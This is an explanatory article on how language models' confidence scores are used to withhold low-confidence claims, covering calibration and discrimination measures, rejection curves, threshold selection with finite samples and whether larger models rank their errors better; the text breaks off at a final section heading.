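# Model confidence and factual accuracy when low-confidence claims are rejected, and the effect of model size

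## Confidence, factual accuracy and the option to withhold a claim

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluent text in which true and false claims look alike. One way to make the text more reliable is to give each claim a confidence score and withhold those that score low. Suppose a model writes a short biography containing ten claims, seven of them true. A system scores each claim and deletes the three with the lowest scores, two of them false. Six of the seven remaining claims are true, so accuracy has risen from 70% to 86%, but the biography has lost one true claim.

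Each of those facts is a claim, a single statement that a reader can check as true or false. A short answer to a question also counts. The rejection ratio is the share of claims withheld (30% here), coverage is the share kept (70%), and retained accuracy is the share of kept claims that are true. Accuracy rose in this example because false claims tended to score lower than true ones, not because the model improved. If the scores had been random, accuracy would have stayed at 70% on average.

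Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked the model DeepSeek Flash for five claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for every claim. Wikipedia supported 83 of the 100 claims, contradicted five and could not settle the other 12. Mean confidence was 0.92 for the supported claims and 0.83 for the contradicted ones. Rejecting claims with confidence below 0.90 would have removed four of the five false claims, along with any true claims below that threshold. Five errors are too few to measure anything precisely, but the overlap between the confidence scores of true and false claims is typical.

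A larger model usually makes fewer mistakes, but its confidence scores may not be better at separating true claims from false ones. That depends partly on where the scores come from.

### What a language model computes

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The software can pick the most probable token every time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, in which case the same question may get different answers on different runs.

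The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Model size usually means the number of parameters, so an "8B" model has eight billion. Developers of commercial systems often keep this number secret, so clean comparisons by size are easiest among models whose parameters anyone can download.

A base model is trained only to predict the next token of text. Developers then train it further on instructions, human preferences or rewards to produce a post-trained model, the kind most people use. This later training favours responses that graders like, and it can change how well the model's probabilities match its accuracy.

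### Five sources of confidence

The most direct score is the probability that the model assigned to its own answer. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as a product over the $L$ tokens of an answer $\hat{y}$ to an input $x$:

$$\hat{p}(\hat{y}\mid x)=\prod_{i=1}^{L}\hat{p}(\hat{y}_i\mid \hat{y}_{<i},x)$$

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give long answers lower scores than short ones, whether or not they are true, because no probability can exceed one. *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a common remedy, which is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Three tokens at 0.9 each have a product of 0.73 and a geometric mean of 0.9. Neither the product nor the geometric mean separates uncertainty about the fact from uncertainty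 about the wording. For example, a model that gives the same answer every time may still get a low score because it splits its probability between "Paris" and "the city of Paris".

P(True) avoids some of that trouble by asking the model whether its own answer is true. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) had models first propose an answer and then evaluate the probability that it was correct. The score is usually the probability of the token "True", often rescaled so that "True" and "False" sum to one. Researchers read this probability from the model's next-token distribution, so the model does not have to write out a number.

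One way to measure confidence is to sample several answers to the same question and count how many agree. If seven of ten match, the confidence is 0.7. Matching by exact wording misses paraphrases, so *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) measures how much the answers differ in meaning. A misconception that the model repeats every time still gets the highest confidence score. Meyer and colleagues drew three extra answers per trivia question, and all three repeated the original mistake in four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors.

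Stated confidence is the simplest to collect because the prompt can ask for a percentage or a phrase such as "fairly sure". Models can also be trained to state their confidence. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained GPT-3 to append a probability to each answer, using its actual accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. The wording of the request matters a good deal. When Meyer and colleagues held the answers fixed and varied only the wording of the request, keeping its meaning the same, between 4% and 9% of answers crossed a confidence cut-off of 0.8.

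The fifth source is a probe, a small classifier that takes as input a model's hidden activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes on the way to the next token. Researchers train the probe on answers already labelled right or wrong. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work reporting that hidden activations can carry signals of truthfulness that the generated text does not express. Probes also take little compute to run. *No Answer Needed* (2025) notes that its probe needs a single pass through the model, while sampling methods typically require 10 to 20 answers.

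Token probability, P(True) and probes are internal signals because they come from numbers inside the model's computation. Stated confidence is the confidence the model reports in its output, which is not guaranteed to match any internal quantity. Agreement also uses only the model's outputs, but it estimates how the model's probability is spread over possible answers. Users of a closed commercial system can often get only agreement and stated confidence. A signal's name in the literature can hide whether it is internal or stated. Meyer and colleagues, for example, had no access to token probabilities, so their "P(True)" is a number the model wrote in a second call, which is a form of stated confidence.

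### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be judged on its calibration and its discrimination. Calibration is how closely the confidence assigned to claims matches how often they are true. If the score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the claims with 80% confidence are true. Discrimination is how well the score ranks true claims above false ones, whatever its numerical values.

If six of ten claims are true, a scorer that gives every claim 0.6 is perfectly calibrated but useless for rejection, because it offers no reason to withhold one claim before another. A scorer that gives 0.99 to each true claim and 0.95 to each false one is badly overconfident, with an average confidence of 97% against an accuracy of 60%, but withholding the four claims it scores lowest leaves only true ones.

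Three measures capture different parts of this contrast. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts $n$ claims into $M$ groups by confidence and averages the gap between accuracy and mean confidence, weighting each group $B_m$ by its size. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard form:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

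The Brier score is the mean squared distance between each confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one:

$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

AUROC, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores above a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Writing $s$ for the scores:

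$$\text{AUROC}=P(s_i>s_j\mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)+\tfrac{1}{2}P(s_i=s_j\mid y_i=1,\,y_j=0)$$

A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking. The two scorers come out as follows, with ten equal-width groups for ECE.

| Measure | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.374 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.240 | 0.361 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Retained accuracy after withholding four claims | 60% on average | 100% |

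The scorer that is useless for rejection does better on two of the three measures. The Brier score reflects discrimination as well as calibration, but here B's overconfidence outweighs its perfect ranking.

B's fault is also easier to repair. A mapping fitted to some labelled examples can bring its scores closer to its actual accuracy, but no such mapping helps A, because identical scores stay identical. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, fitted such a mapping to the P(True) scores of Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on trivia questions. The Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189, while AUROC stayed at 0.779 because the mapping didn't change the order of the answers.

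Guo and colleagues found that making an image classifier deeper or wider could reduce its errors while increasing its expected calibration error (ECE). This is evidence about calibration, and it doesn't show whether the larger network was any worse at ranking its right answers above its wrong ones. ECE is also noisy in small studies. If 99 answers are split into ten equal groups, each group has about ten answers, so changing one label moves that group's accuracy by about ten percentage points.

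### How claims get their labels, and what wrong labels do

Each of these measures requires every claim to be labeled true or false. The simplest way to grade short answers is to check for an exact match in a list of reference answers. This rejects correct answers that are worded differently, so some studies count overlapping words instead, and others use a second language model to compare the answer with the reference.

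Because a biography has no single reference answer, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FACTSCORE*, had people check each fact in generated biographies against Wikipedia. For the tenth of the data labelled by two people, the two agreed between 88% and 96% of the time, depending on the model that wrote the text. An automated version retrieves Wikipedia passages and has a language model judge each fact against them. Its estimates of overall accuracy came within about two points of the human ones. Both versions test whether Wikipedia supports a fact, which is close to testing whether it is true but not the same. When the researchers rechecked 30 facts labelled unsupported from one system, they found that annotators had mislabelled a tenth of them.

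Most research on confidence relies on automated graders without checking them. *A Tale of Two Error Categories* (Ilia and Aziz, 2026) surveyed 67 papers on uncertainty in generated text. Six used human labels and 61 used an automated grader, but only 14 of those 61 compared the grader with human judgment.

Skipping that check can understate a model's accuracy, as an audit by Meyer and colleagues shows. They put 100 questions from TriviaQA, a standard collection of trivia questions, to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, then inspected every answer that exact matching had marked wrong. Four of DeepSeek's answers and three of Sonnet's were right. In one case, the reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model's answer of eight was correct. After the researchers corrected these errors and dropped one disputed question, measured accuracy rose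 from 0.86 to 0.909 for DeepSeek and from 0.88 to 0.919 for Sonnet. The model grader in their biography test did worse. It marked 20 claims as contradicted by Wikipedia, but inspection confirmed only five.

An audit that rechecks only the answers marked wrong can never lower the measured accuracy, because it would miss any wrong answers that graders had marked correct. Such mistakes seem to be rare with exact matching. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 responses and found 40 correct ones that exact matching had marked wrong, while all 64 that it had marked correct were correct. They chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so the counts do not give an overall error rate.

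Wrong labels distort measures of both accuracy and confidence. A correct, high-confidence answer that is labeled incorrect looks like overconfidence. In the example above, if the grader marks one of the six true claims as false, scorer B's AUROC drops from 1 to 0.90 and its retained accuracy after four rejections drops from 100% to 83%, although the model and its scores haven't changed.

Santilli and colleagues distinguish grading errors that are unrelated to the confidence score from errors that correlate with it. The first kind adds noise and pulls AUROC toward 0.5 without favouring any method. The second kind can make a method look better or worse than it is. Their main example is answer length. The product of an answer's token probabilities falls as the answer gets longer, and some graders based on word overlap also mark long answers down, so the score and the grade are correlated for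 a reason unrelated to truth. In their tests across four datasets and four models, answer length used alone as a confidence score was competitive under such graders but ranked last when a language model did the grading.

For that reason, they recommend using language models as graders after checking them against human labels, and they warn against using the same model to grade answers and supply the confidence. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that deliberately choosing a grader can improve a particular method's rank. Ilia and Aziz found that poor grading harms the best confidence signals most. For an 8B Llama model on ambiguous questions, P(True) ranked first of seven methods under human labels, but between sixth and seventh on average under the poorest graders. A study may therefore find no benefit from model size because of a weak grader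 rather than a weak confidence signal.

### From Chow's rule to selective question answering

In 1970, long before language models, C. K. Chow published the optimal rule for a system that sorts inputs into categories and may decline to decide. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) describes the problem with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, $c$ (less than one half) for a rejection and 0 for a correct answer. If the best answer is correct with probability $p$, giving it has an expected penalty of $1-p$, so the system should answer only when $1-p<c$, that is, when $p>1-c$. With a rejection penalty of 0.2, it should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

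Chow's rule requires the true probabilities. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, a survey by Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues (2021), points out that the rule is not appropriate when confidence scores are estimated from data, as they always are for language models. An overconfident system that follows the rule will answer too often.

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applies selective classification to deep networks. The user sets an acceptable error rate, and an algorithm uses labelled examples to find a confidence cut-off that meets it with high probability while keeping as many predictions as it can. The confidence scores only need to rank predictions well by how likely they are to be correct. The paper's image classifier was right on 93.5% of one standard test set when it had to answer everything. With a target of 1% error, it answered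 79% of the images and got 0.9% of those wrong. The guarantee assumes that future inputs resemble the labelled examples.

*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) tested how well a question-answering system can reject wrong answers when users ask unfamiliar kinds of questions. The model was trained on one collection of questions and tested on an even mixture of that collection and an unfamiliar one. When the system rejected answers to which the model gave a low probability, it could answer 48% of questions at 80% accuracy. The model was especially overconfident on the unfamiliar questions, so wrong answers to them ranked above right answers to familiar ones. This uneven miscalibration also damages discrimination, and no single rescaling of the scores can undo it. Using a second, small classifier trained to predict the model's errors raised the share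 of questions answered at 80% accuracy to 56%. A perfect ranking of the same answers would have allowed 75%.

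## How to read a rejection curve

A result such as "56% of questions answered at 80% accuracy" describes a system at one confidence cut-off. A rejection curve shows how retained accuracy changes as the cut-off rises. The horizontal axis is the rejection ratio, which is 0 when every claim is kept, and the vertical axis is retained accuracy. Many papers instead plot a risk-coverage curve, which shows the error rate of the kept claims against coverage. This is the same curve flipped both vertically and horizontally.

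### Why withholding claims can raise accuracy

Let $a$ be the accuracy of all the claims, $c$ the coverage, and $a_{\text{kept}}$ and $a_{\text{out}}$ the accuracy of the kept and withheld claims. Overall accuracy is the weighted average of the two groups, $a = c\,a_{\text{kept}} + (1-c)\,a_{\text{out}}$, which rearranges to

$$a_{\text{kept}} - a = (1-c)\,(a_{\text{kept}} - a_{\text{out}})$$

Rejection raises accuracy exactly when the withheld claims are less accurate than the kept ones. In the biography example, the system kept seven claims with an accuracy of 86% and withheld three with an accuracy of 33%. The gain is the share of claims withheld (0.3) times the difference between the two accuracies, or about 16 percentage points.

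Nothing here requires calibration, but calibration makes the gain predictable without labels. If the scores are calibrated, the accuracy of the claims whose confidence $s$ is at least a threshold $t$ is simply their mean confidence:

$$P(\text{true}\mid s\ge t)=\mathbb{E}[\,s\mid s\ge t\,]$$

A calibrated model's curve never falls, apart from sampling noise, because withheld claims have lower confidence than kept ones. How far it rises depends on how widely the confidences are spread. For example, if a calibrated model is 75% accurate and gives every claim a confidence of 0.75, its curve is flat. If another calibrated model with the same accuracy has confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, withholding the lower half leaves claims between 0.75 and 1, and retained accuracy rises to 87.5%.

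### Two models with ten claims each

Suppose two models each make ten claims. Ordered from most to least confident, with T for true and F for false, they are:

- Model A: T T T T F T F T F F
- Model B: T T T F T T T T T F

Withholding claims from the right-hand end, two at a time, gives these retained accuracies.

| Rejection ratio | Claims kept | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 60% | 80% |
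| 20% | 8 | 75% | 87.5% |
| 40% | 6 | 83% | 83% |
| 60% | 4 | 100% | 75% |

Model B is right more often, but A is better at ranking its true claims above its false ones. A has 24 pairs of one true and one false claim, and it ranks the true claim higher in 21 of them, for an AUROC of 0.875. B gets 11 of 16 pairs in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.69. The better choice depends on how many claims the user is willing to lose. B's remaining claims are more accurate if the system withholds 20% of claims, and A's are more accurate if it withholds 60%.

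### The parts of the curve

The left end of the curve is the model's overall accuracy, 60% for A and 80% for B. Confidence scores don't affect this point because the system keeps every claim.

As the curve moves right, its slope depends on which claims the system withholds at each step. A's two least confident claims are both false, so its curve climbs as steeply as it can at first. B's curve dips between 20% and 40% because the two claims withheld there are both true. A curve dips whenever the next claims withheld are more accurate than the average of those still kept. For example, if a model's remaining claims are 95% accurate, withholding a batch that is 96% accurate lowers the curve slightly.

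Two reference lines help in judging the height of a curve. Random rejection gives a flat line at overall accuracy, on average. Perfect rejection withholds every false claim before any true one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, write its retained accuracy at coverage $c$ as

$$\overline{\text{acc}}(a,c)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\le a\\[2pt] a/c & \text{if } c>a\end{cases}$$

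This line reaches 100% at a rejection ratio of 40% for A, when all four false claims have been rejected, and at 20% for B. A less accurate model therefore has to reject more claims to reach 100%, even with perfect confidence scores.

The right end of the curve is noisy because few claims remain. With four claims left, changing one label changes retained accuracy by 25 percentage points. Larger samples have the same problem at higher rejection ratios. If a model is 90% accurate on 1,000 claims, the sampling error is about two points either way, but at a rejection ratio of 95% only 50 claims remain and the error grows to about eight points. Tied scores can also make this end unreliable. If a third of the claims share the top score, no threshold can separate them, so once only those claims remain, the curve depends on how the software breaks the tie.

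Curves can also cross. Farquhar and colleagues compared several confidence scores on 150 factual claims from biographies written by GPT-4. A version of semantic entropy gave the highest accuracy on the retained claims up to a rejection ratio of 20%, but not beyond it. The best score may therefore depend on whether a user can withhold only a tenth of the claims or as many as half.

### The area under the curve

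Researchers often reduce a curve to one number. Farquhar and colleagues introduced the area under the rejection accuracy curve (AURAC), which is the average retained accuracy over many thresholds. Averaged over the four points in the table, B has the larger area, 81.5% against 79.6%.

AURAC depends on both how often the model is right and how well its confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, so a high AURAC on its own is not evidence of a good confidence signal. A model with 80% accuracy and random scores would have an AURAC of about 80%, which is higher than A's on these four points.

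The corresponding number for the risk-coverage curve is AURC, where lower is better. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, who train language models to reduce it, compute it for $N$ claims as

$$\text{AURC}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}R_{(i)}$$

where $R_{(i)}$ is the error rate among the $i$ most confident claims. If both measures use every step of the curve, AURC is one minus AURAC. Over all ten steps, A has an AURC of 0.164 and B 0.120.

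The same sum can be rearranged to give each false claim a weight. A false claim in place $p$ from the top counts in the error rate of every kept set that includes it, so its weight is

$$w_p=\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{p+1}+\dots+\frac{1}{N}$$

With ten claims ranked by confidence, an error in the highest-confidence claim has a weight of 2.93 and an error in the lowest-confidence claim has a weight of 0.1, so the first error counts about 29 times as much as the second.

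Researchers disagree about whether AURC should weight confident errors so heavily. Luo and colleagues consider the weighting sensible because a confident error stays in the kept set as the threshold rises. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider it excessive and point out that AURC can improve while the ranking gets worse. For example, if Model B's two false claims move from places 4 and 10 to places 6 and 7, AUROC falls from 0.69 to 0.63, but AURC improves from 0.120 to 0.112. Traub and colleagues' argument is stronger for a system that will withhold only a small share of claims, because half of the thresholds that AURC averages over reject at least half of the claims.

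Their alternative, AUGRC, counts the false claims that get through as a share of all claims, including the withheld ones, and averages that share over all coverages. In a large sample without ties, it depends only on accuracy and AUROC:

$$\text{AUGRC}=(1-\text{AUROC})\,a(1-a)+\tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

The first term comes from false claims that rank above true ones. The second would remain even with perfect ranking. A scores 0.03 + 0.08 = 0.11 and B scores 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.07, where lower is better. B has the better score because it makes fewer mistakes, even though poor ranking adds more to its score than to A's. The choice of measure also matters. When Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the order of the scores on five of the datasets.

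### The prediction rejection ratio

The prediction rejection ratio (PRR) attempts to separate ranking from accuracy by placing the curve between the random and perfect lines. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph*, use the formula

$$\text{PRR}=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{score}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{perfect}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

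where each AUC is the area under one of the three curves. On the four points in the table, A's average retained accuracy is 79.6%, against 60% for random rejection and 83.75% for perfect rejection. Its PRR is 19.6/23.75, or about 0.82. B's average is 81.5%, but random rejection would already give 80% and perfect rejection would give 95%, so its PRR is only about 0.10.

A PRR of 0 means the scores do no better than chance. A negative value means rejection makes the remaining answers worse. For example, Vashurin and colleagues tested P(True) on two base models with 7 and 12 billion parameters and found a PRR of −0.51 on outputs of 7 to 24 characters.

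PRR also works for answers that are partly right. A summary or translation usually gets a quality score between 0 and 1, and to compute an AUROC, researchers must choose a cut-off above which the answer counts as correct. Vashurin and colleagues note that this choice has been quite arbitrary, which makes results hard to compare between papers. A rejection curve doesn't need a cut-off because it can plot the average quality of the kept answers.

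PRR also involves an arbitrary choice of where to stop. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2026) uses only the first half of the curve, on the grounds that rejecting more than 50% of answers is rarely practical. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) stops at 75%. The stopping point makes a large difference for the two example models.

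| Part of the curve used | PRR of model A | PRR of model B |
|---|---|---|
| Four points: 0, 20, 40 and 60% | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Every step up to 50% | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Every step up to 70% | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Every step up to 90% | 0.82 | 0.48 |

A ranks claims better than B in every row, but B's score varies almost fivefold across the rows. B does badly at a rejection ratio of 60%, because one of the four remaining claims is false. Beyond that it does perfectly, because only its top three claims remain and all are true. The curve would be smoother with thousands of claims, but a PRR computed only up to 50% rejection still isn't comparable with one computed over the whole curve.

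A rejection curve also depends on the questions. Goloburda and colleagues tested the same five models on questions with one correct answer and on questions with several acceptable ones, such as a request to name one faction in a war. The average PRR of stated confidence was 0.61 on the first kind and 0.26 on the second. Changing the model, the confidence score or the set of questions can therefore change the curve.

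### Comparing models of different accuracy

Larger models are usually more accurate, so the curves for models of different sizes nearly always start at different heights. AURAC and AURC favour the more accurate model even if its confidence scores are no better. AUROC and PRR avoid this by measuring how well each model ranks its own claims, but they can mislead in the other direction.

In a hypothetical example, a small model and a large model answer the same 100 questions. The small model gets 60 right. It also makes 30 guesses with very low confidence, all wrong, and repeats 10 common misconceptions as confidently as it gives its correct answers. The large model has learned the answers to those 30 questions and gives them with high confidence, but it still repeats the 10 misconceptions.

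| Measure | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.875 | 0.5 |
| Retained accuracy after withholding 30% | 86% | 90% |

The large model has higher retained accuracy at every rejection ratio, even though, by AUROC, its confidence no longer separates any of its errors from its correct answers. Its AUROC fell because it no longer makes the errors that were easy to detect, not because its confidence became less reliable on any particular question. The errors that remain were always hard to detect.

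For this reason, no single measure is enough to decide whether a larger model has "better confidence". Someone choosing a model should compare retained accuracy at the rejection ratio they can tolerate, or coverage at the accuracy they need. In the ten-claim example, a user who needs at least 85% accuracy can keep four of A's claims or nine of B's, while a user who needs 95% can keep four of A's or three of B's. Someone studying the confidence signal itself needs AUROC or PRR, along with overall accuracy. *The Map of Misbelief* (Hajji, Bouguerra and Arnez, 2025) reports AUROC, AURAC and PRR together, which makes it easier to see whether an advantage comes from accuracy or from ranking.

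### Why recalibration leaves the curve unchanged

As the Qwen3-14B example showed, recalibration can improve the Brier score without changing AUROC. Shen (2026) proves in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* that the whole rejection curve stays the same whenever the new scores are a strictly increasing function of the old ones, so that a higher old score always gives a higher new one.

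The proof is short. Let $g$ be the function, and let a threshold keep every claim with a score of at least $s_k$, the lowest score among the kept claims. Because $g$ is strictly increasing,

$$s_i\ge s_k \iff g(s_i)\ge g(s_k)$$

A threshold of $g(s_k)$ on the new scores therefore keeps the same claims. The reverse also holds, so the old and new scores allow exactly the same sets of kept claims. Coverage and retained accuracy depend only on which claims are kept, so every point on the curve is unchanged, as are AUROC, AURAC and PRR.

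Recalibration is still useful because it lets a user choose a threshold based on the accuracy required. A threshold of 0.9 on raw scores might leave claims that are only 70% accurate, whereas claims with calibrated scores of 0.9 or above are at least 90% accurate on average. The mapping from raw to calibrated scores holds only for the kind of task it was fitted on.

Calibration preserves the full order of the scores only if it is strictly increasing, and some methods give several different scores the same new value. Histogram binning, for instance, sorts scores into a few groups and assigns one confidence to each group, so it loses the order within each group. Rabanser and Papernot treat isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls, as preserving the order. Shen points out that the curve can have flat stretches, which create ties and leave fewer thresholds to choose from. Vashurin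 and colleagues use a variant that keeps the original order.

Temperature scaling, one of the most common methods, is strictly increasing when applied to a single confidence score per claim, so the proof holds. But researchers often apply it to a model's whole distribution over possible answers, dividing all the raw scores by the same number $T$ before turning them into probabilities. This can change how claims from different questions rank by confidence. Suppose a model splits one question between two answers at 0.51 and 0.49, and on another question gives 0.77 to one answer and 0.0575 to each of four others. With $T=2$, the top probabilities become 0.505 and 0.478, so the top answer to the second question now ranks below the top answer to the first. Rabanser and Papernot report that such changes can improve rejection slightly, but that the effect is inherently limited.

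### The gap to perfect rejection

Rabanser and Papernot study the distance between the perfect line and the actual curve at each coverage, which they call the selective classification gap. They show that it is no larger than the sum of five terms:

$$\Delta(c)\le \varepsilon_{\text{Bayes}}+\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}+\varepsilon_{\text{rank}}+\varepsilon_{\text{stat}}+\varepsilon_{\text{misc}}$$

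The Bayes term covers uncertainty that no model could remove, such as when a question gives too little information to determine the answer. The approximation term covers cases where a more capable model would have predicted better. The ranking term is the accuracy lost by keeping claims by their confidence scores instead of keeping the same number of claims with the highest true probability of being correct. The statistical term comes from testing on a finite sample. The last term covers practical problems, including incomplete training and differences between the training data and the questions in use.

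Reaching the perfect line requires knowing whether each claim is correct, not just how likely it is to be correct. The calibrated model from earlier, with confidences spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, has a PRR of only 0.58 over the whole curve, even if no one could make better estimates. A PRR well below 1 can therefore result from questions that are hard to predict or from poor confidence scores.

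In experiments with image classifiers, temperature scaling reduced expected calibration error but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging the predictions of five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because averaging can change how the images rank by confidence. Rabanser and Papernot found the same pattern in a small test with five fine-tuned copies of Gemma 3 4B, a Google language model. A method needs extra information about which answers are wrong to change the curve, such as disagreement between models or a classifier trained on hidden activations.

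In the same paper, Rabanser and Papernot compared the 4B and 12B versions of Gemma 3 on two multiple-choice tests, using the probability of the first answer token as the confidence score. The area of the gap over the whole curve, called excess AURC or E-AURC, was smaller for the 12B model on both tests. They conclude that greater capacity reduces the gap.

This is where the difference in accuracy becomes a problem. Traub and colleagues warn that E-AURC still depends on overall accuracy, although its inventors intended it to measure ranking alone. With random scores, the area between the perfect line and the actual curve is

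$$\int_0^1 \overline{\text{acc}}(a,c)\,dc-a=-a\ln a$$

The gap for random scores is 0.31 at 60% accuracy and 0.18 at 80%, so a more accurate model has a smaller gap even when its scores contain no information. PRR over the whole curve is one minus the ratio of the measured gap to this random gap. The last two columns of the table below follow from the accuracies and gaps that Rabanser and Papernot report.

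| Test and model | Accuracy | E-AURC | Gap with random scores | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 56.2% | 0.114 | 0.324 | 0.65 |
| ARC-Challenge, 12B | 68.9% | 0.091 | 0.257 | 0.65 |
| MMLU, 4B | 59.6% | 0.107 | 0.308 | 0.65 |
| MMLU, 12B | 74.5% | 0.082 | 0.219 | 0.63 |

The 12B model has no advantage once the random gap is taken into account. Its higher accuracy can explain the whole reduction in E-AURC. Two models and two tests are weak evidence about the effect of size in general, but the example shows how easy it is to mistake better accuracy for better confidence. Rabanser and Papernot caution that the five terms interact, since a more capable model may be better at both answering and ranking.

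When the MMLU questions were split by how noisy they appeared to be, the 4B model's E-AURC was 0.018 on the least noisy quarter and 0.316 on the noisiest. Random scores can produce an E-AURC of at most about 0.37 at any accuracy, so PRR on the noisiest quarter can't have been above about 0.14. The confidence scores were therefore close to useless on the noisiest questions, where a user would most want them.

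### Choosing a threshold from a finite sample

A system has to fix its threshold before it receives new claims, usually by using a labelled sample. Suppose 20 claims in the sample score above some threshold and all are true. The observed error rate is zero, but a threshold with a real error rate of 5% would give 20 correct claims in a row more than a third of the time.

The Clopper–Pearson bound, which Shen uses for this purpose, puts a limit on how wrong the observed rate could be. If a threshold keeps $n$ labelled claims and $k$ of them are false, the bound is the error rate $p$ at which the chance of seeing $k$ or fewer errors is only $\delta$:

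$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^{j}(1-p)^{n-j}=\delta$$

Setting $\delta$ to 0.05 gives a bound with 95% confidence. With no errors, the equation reduces to $(1-p)^n=\delta$, so

$$p=1-\delta^{1/n}$$

If 20 kept claims contain no errors, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is $1-0.05^{1/20}$, or about 14%, so the result is compatible with one error in every seven claims. Showing that the error rate is below 5% takes 59 kept claims without an error, and showing that it is below 1% takes 299. Some errors are acceptable if the sample is larger. For example, ten errors among 200 kept claims, an observed rate of 5%, give an upper bound of a little over 8%.

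This calculation applies to one threshold chosen in advance. In practice, people try many thresholds and pick the one with the best result, which may be best in that sample by chance. If each of 20 bounds has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low could be much higher than 5%.

The simplest correction is to divide $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, each must pass at $\delta=0.05/20=0.0025$, which limits the total chance of a mistake to at most 5%. The bound on the error rate for 20 error-free claims then rises from 14% to 26%, and showing an error rate below 5% takes 117 error-free claims instead of 59. The correction is conservative because neighbouring thresholds keep mostly the same claims, so their bounds tend to fail together.

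Shen's procedure computes the corrected bound for every distinct confidence level in the sample and picks the lowest threshold that meets the required error rate. If none does, the system passes every question to a person. With 200 labelled questions per test, only three of 22 combinations of model and test had such a threshold for a 20% error limit, and none had one for 10%.

The guarantee covers the average error rate of the kept claims, not each claim separately. It assumes that new claims come independently from the same source as the labelled ones. Ten facts from one biography aren't independent, because a model that confuses two people with the same name may get most of them wrong. Conformal filtering, a related method for long answers, handles this by treating each answer, rather than each claim, as the unit.

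## Why training produces calibrated confidence, and what size should change in theory

Pretraining, the next-token training that produces a base model, includes no direct test of whether the model's confidence in an answer matches how often such answers are true, so it is surprising that many base models are calibrated. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* for one kind of confidence, the agreement between sampled answers. They argue that a miscalibrated model could lower its training loss with an easy change, and that pretraining tends to find such changes. The argument doesn't directly involve model size, so if it is right, small base models should be about as well calibrated as large ones, and any advantage of size must have another cause.

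### Treating answers as classes

Suppose a model answers "What is the capital of France?" 50 times, with each token sampled from the model's own probabilities. The wording varies, but 35 answers mean Paris, ten mean Rome and five mean Berlin. Grouping the answers by meaning turns the model into a classifier that gives Paris a probability of 0.7, Rome 0.2 and Berlin 0.1.

Let $B_x(z)$ be the group to which answer $z$ to question $x$ belongs. The probability of group $k$ is the total probability of all its wordings:

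$$\pi_x(k)=\sum_{z:\,B_x(z)=k}p(z\mid x)$$

The confidence $v$ is the probability of the largest group, $k^*$. The model is calibrated if, among questions with confidence $v$, the largest group matches the reference answer $y$ a share $v$ of the time:

$$P\bigl(B_x(y)=k^*\mid v\bigr)=v$$

This definition is based on whether the most common answer is correct, not whether a randomly drawn answer is. A system that uses this definition to reject claims should therefore output the most common answer.

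### Why miscalibration leaves an easy improvement

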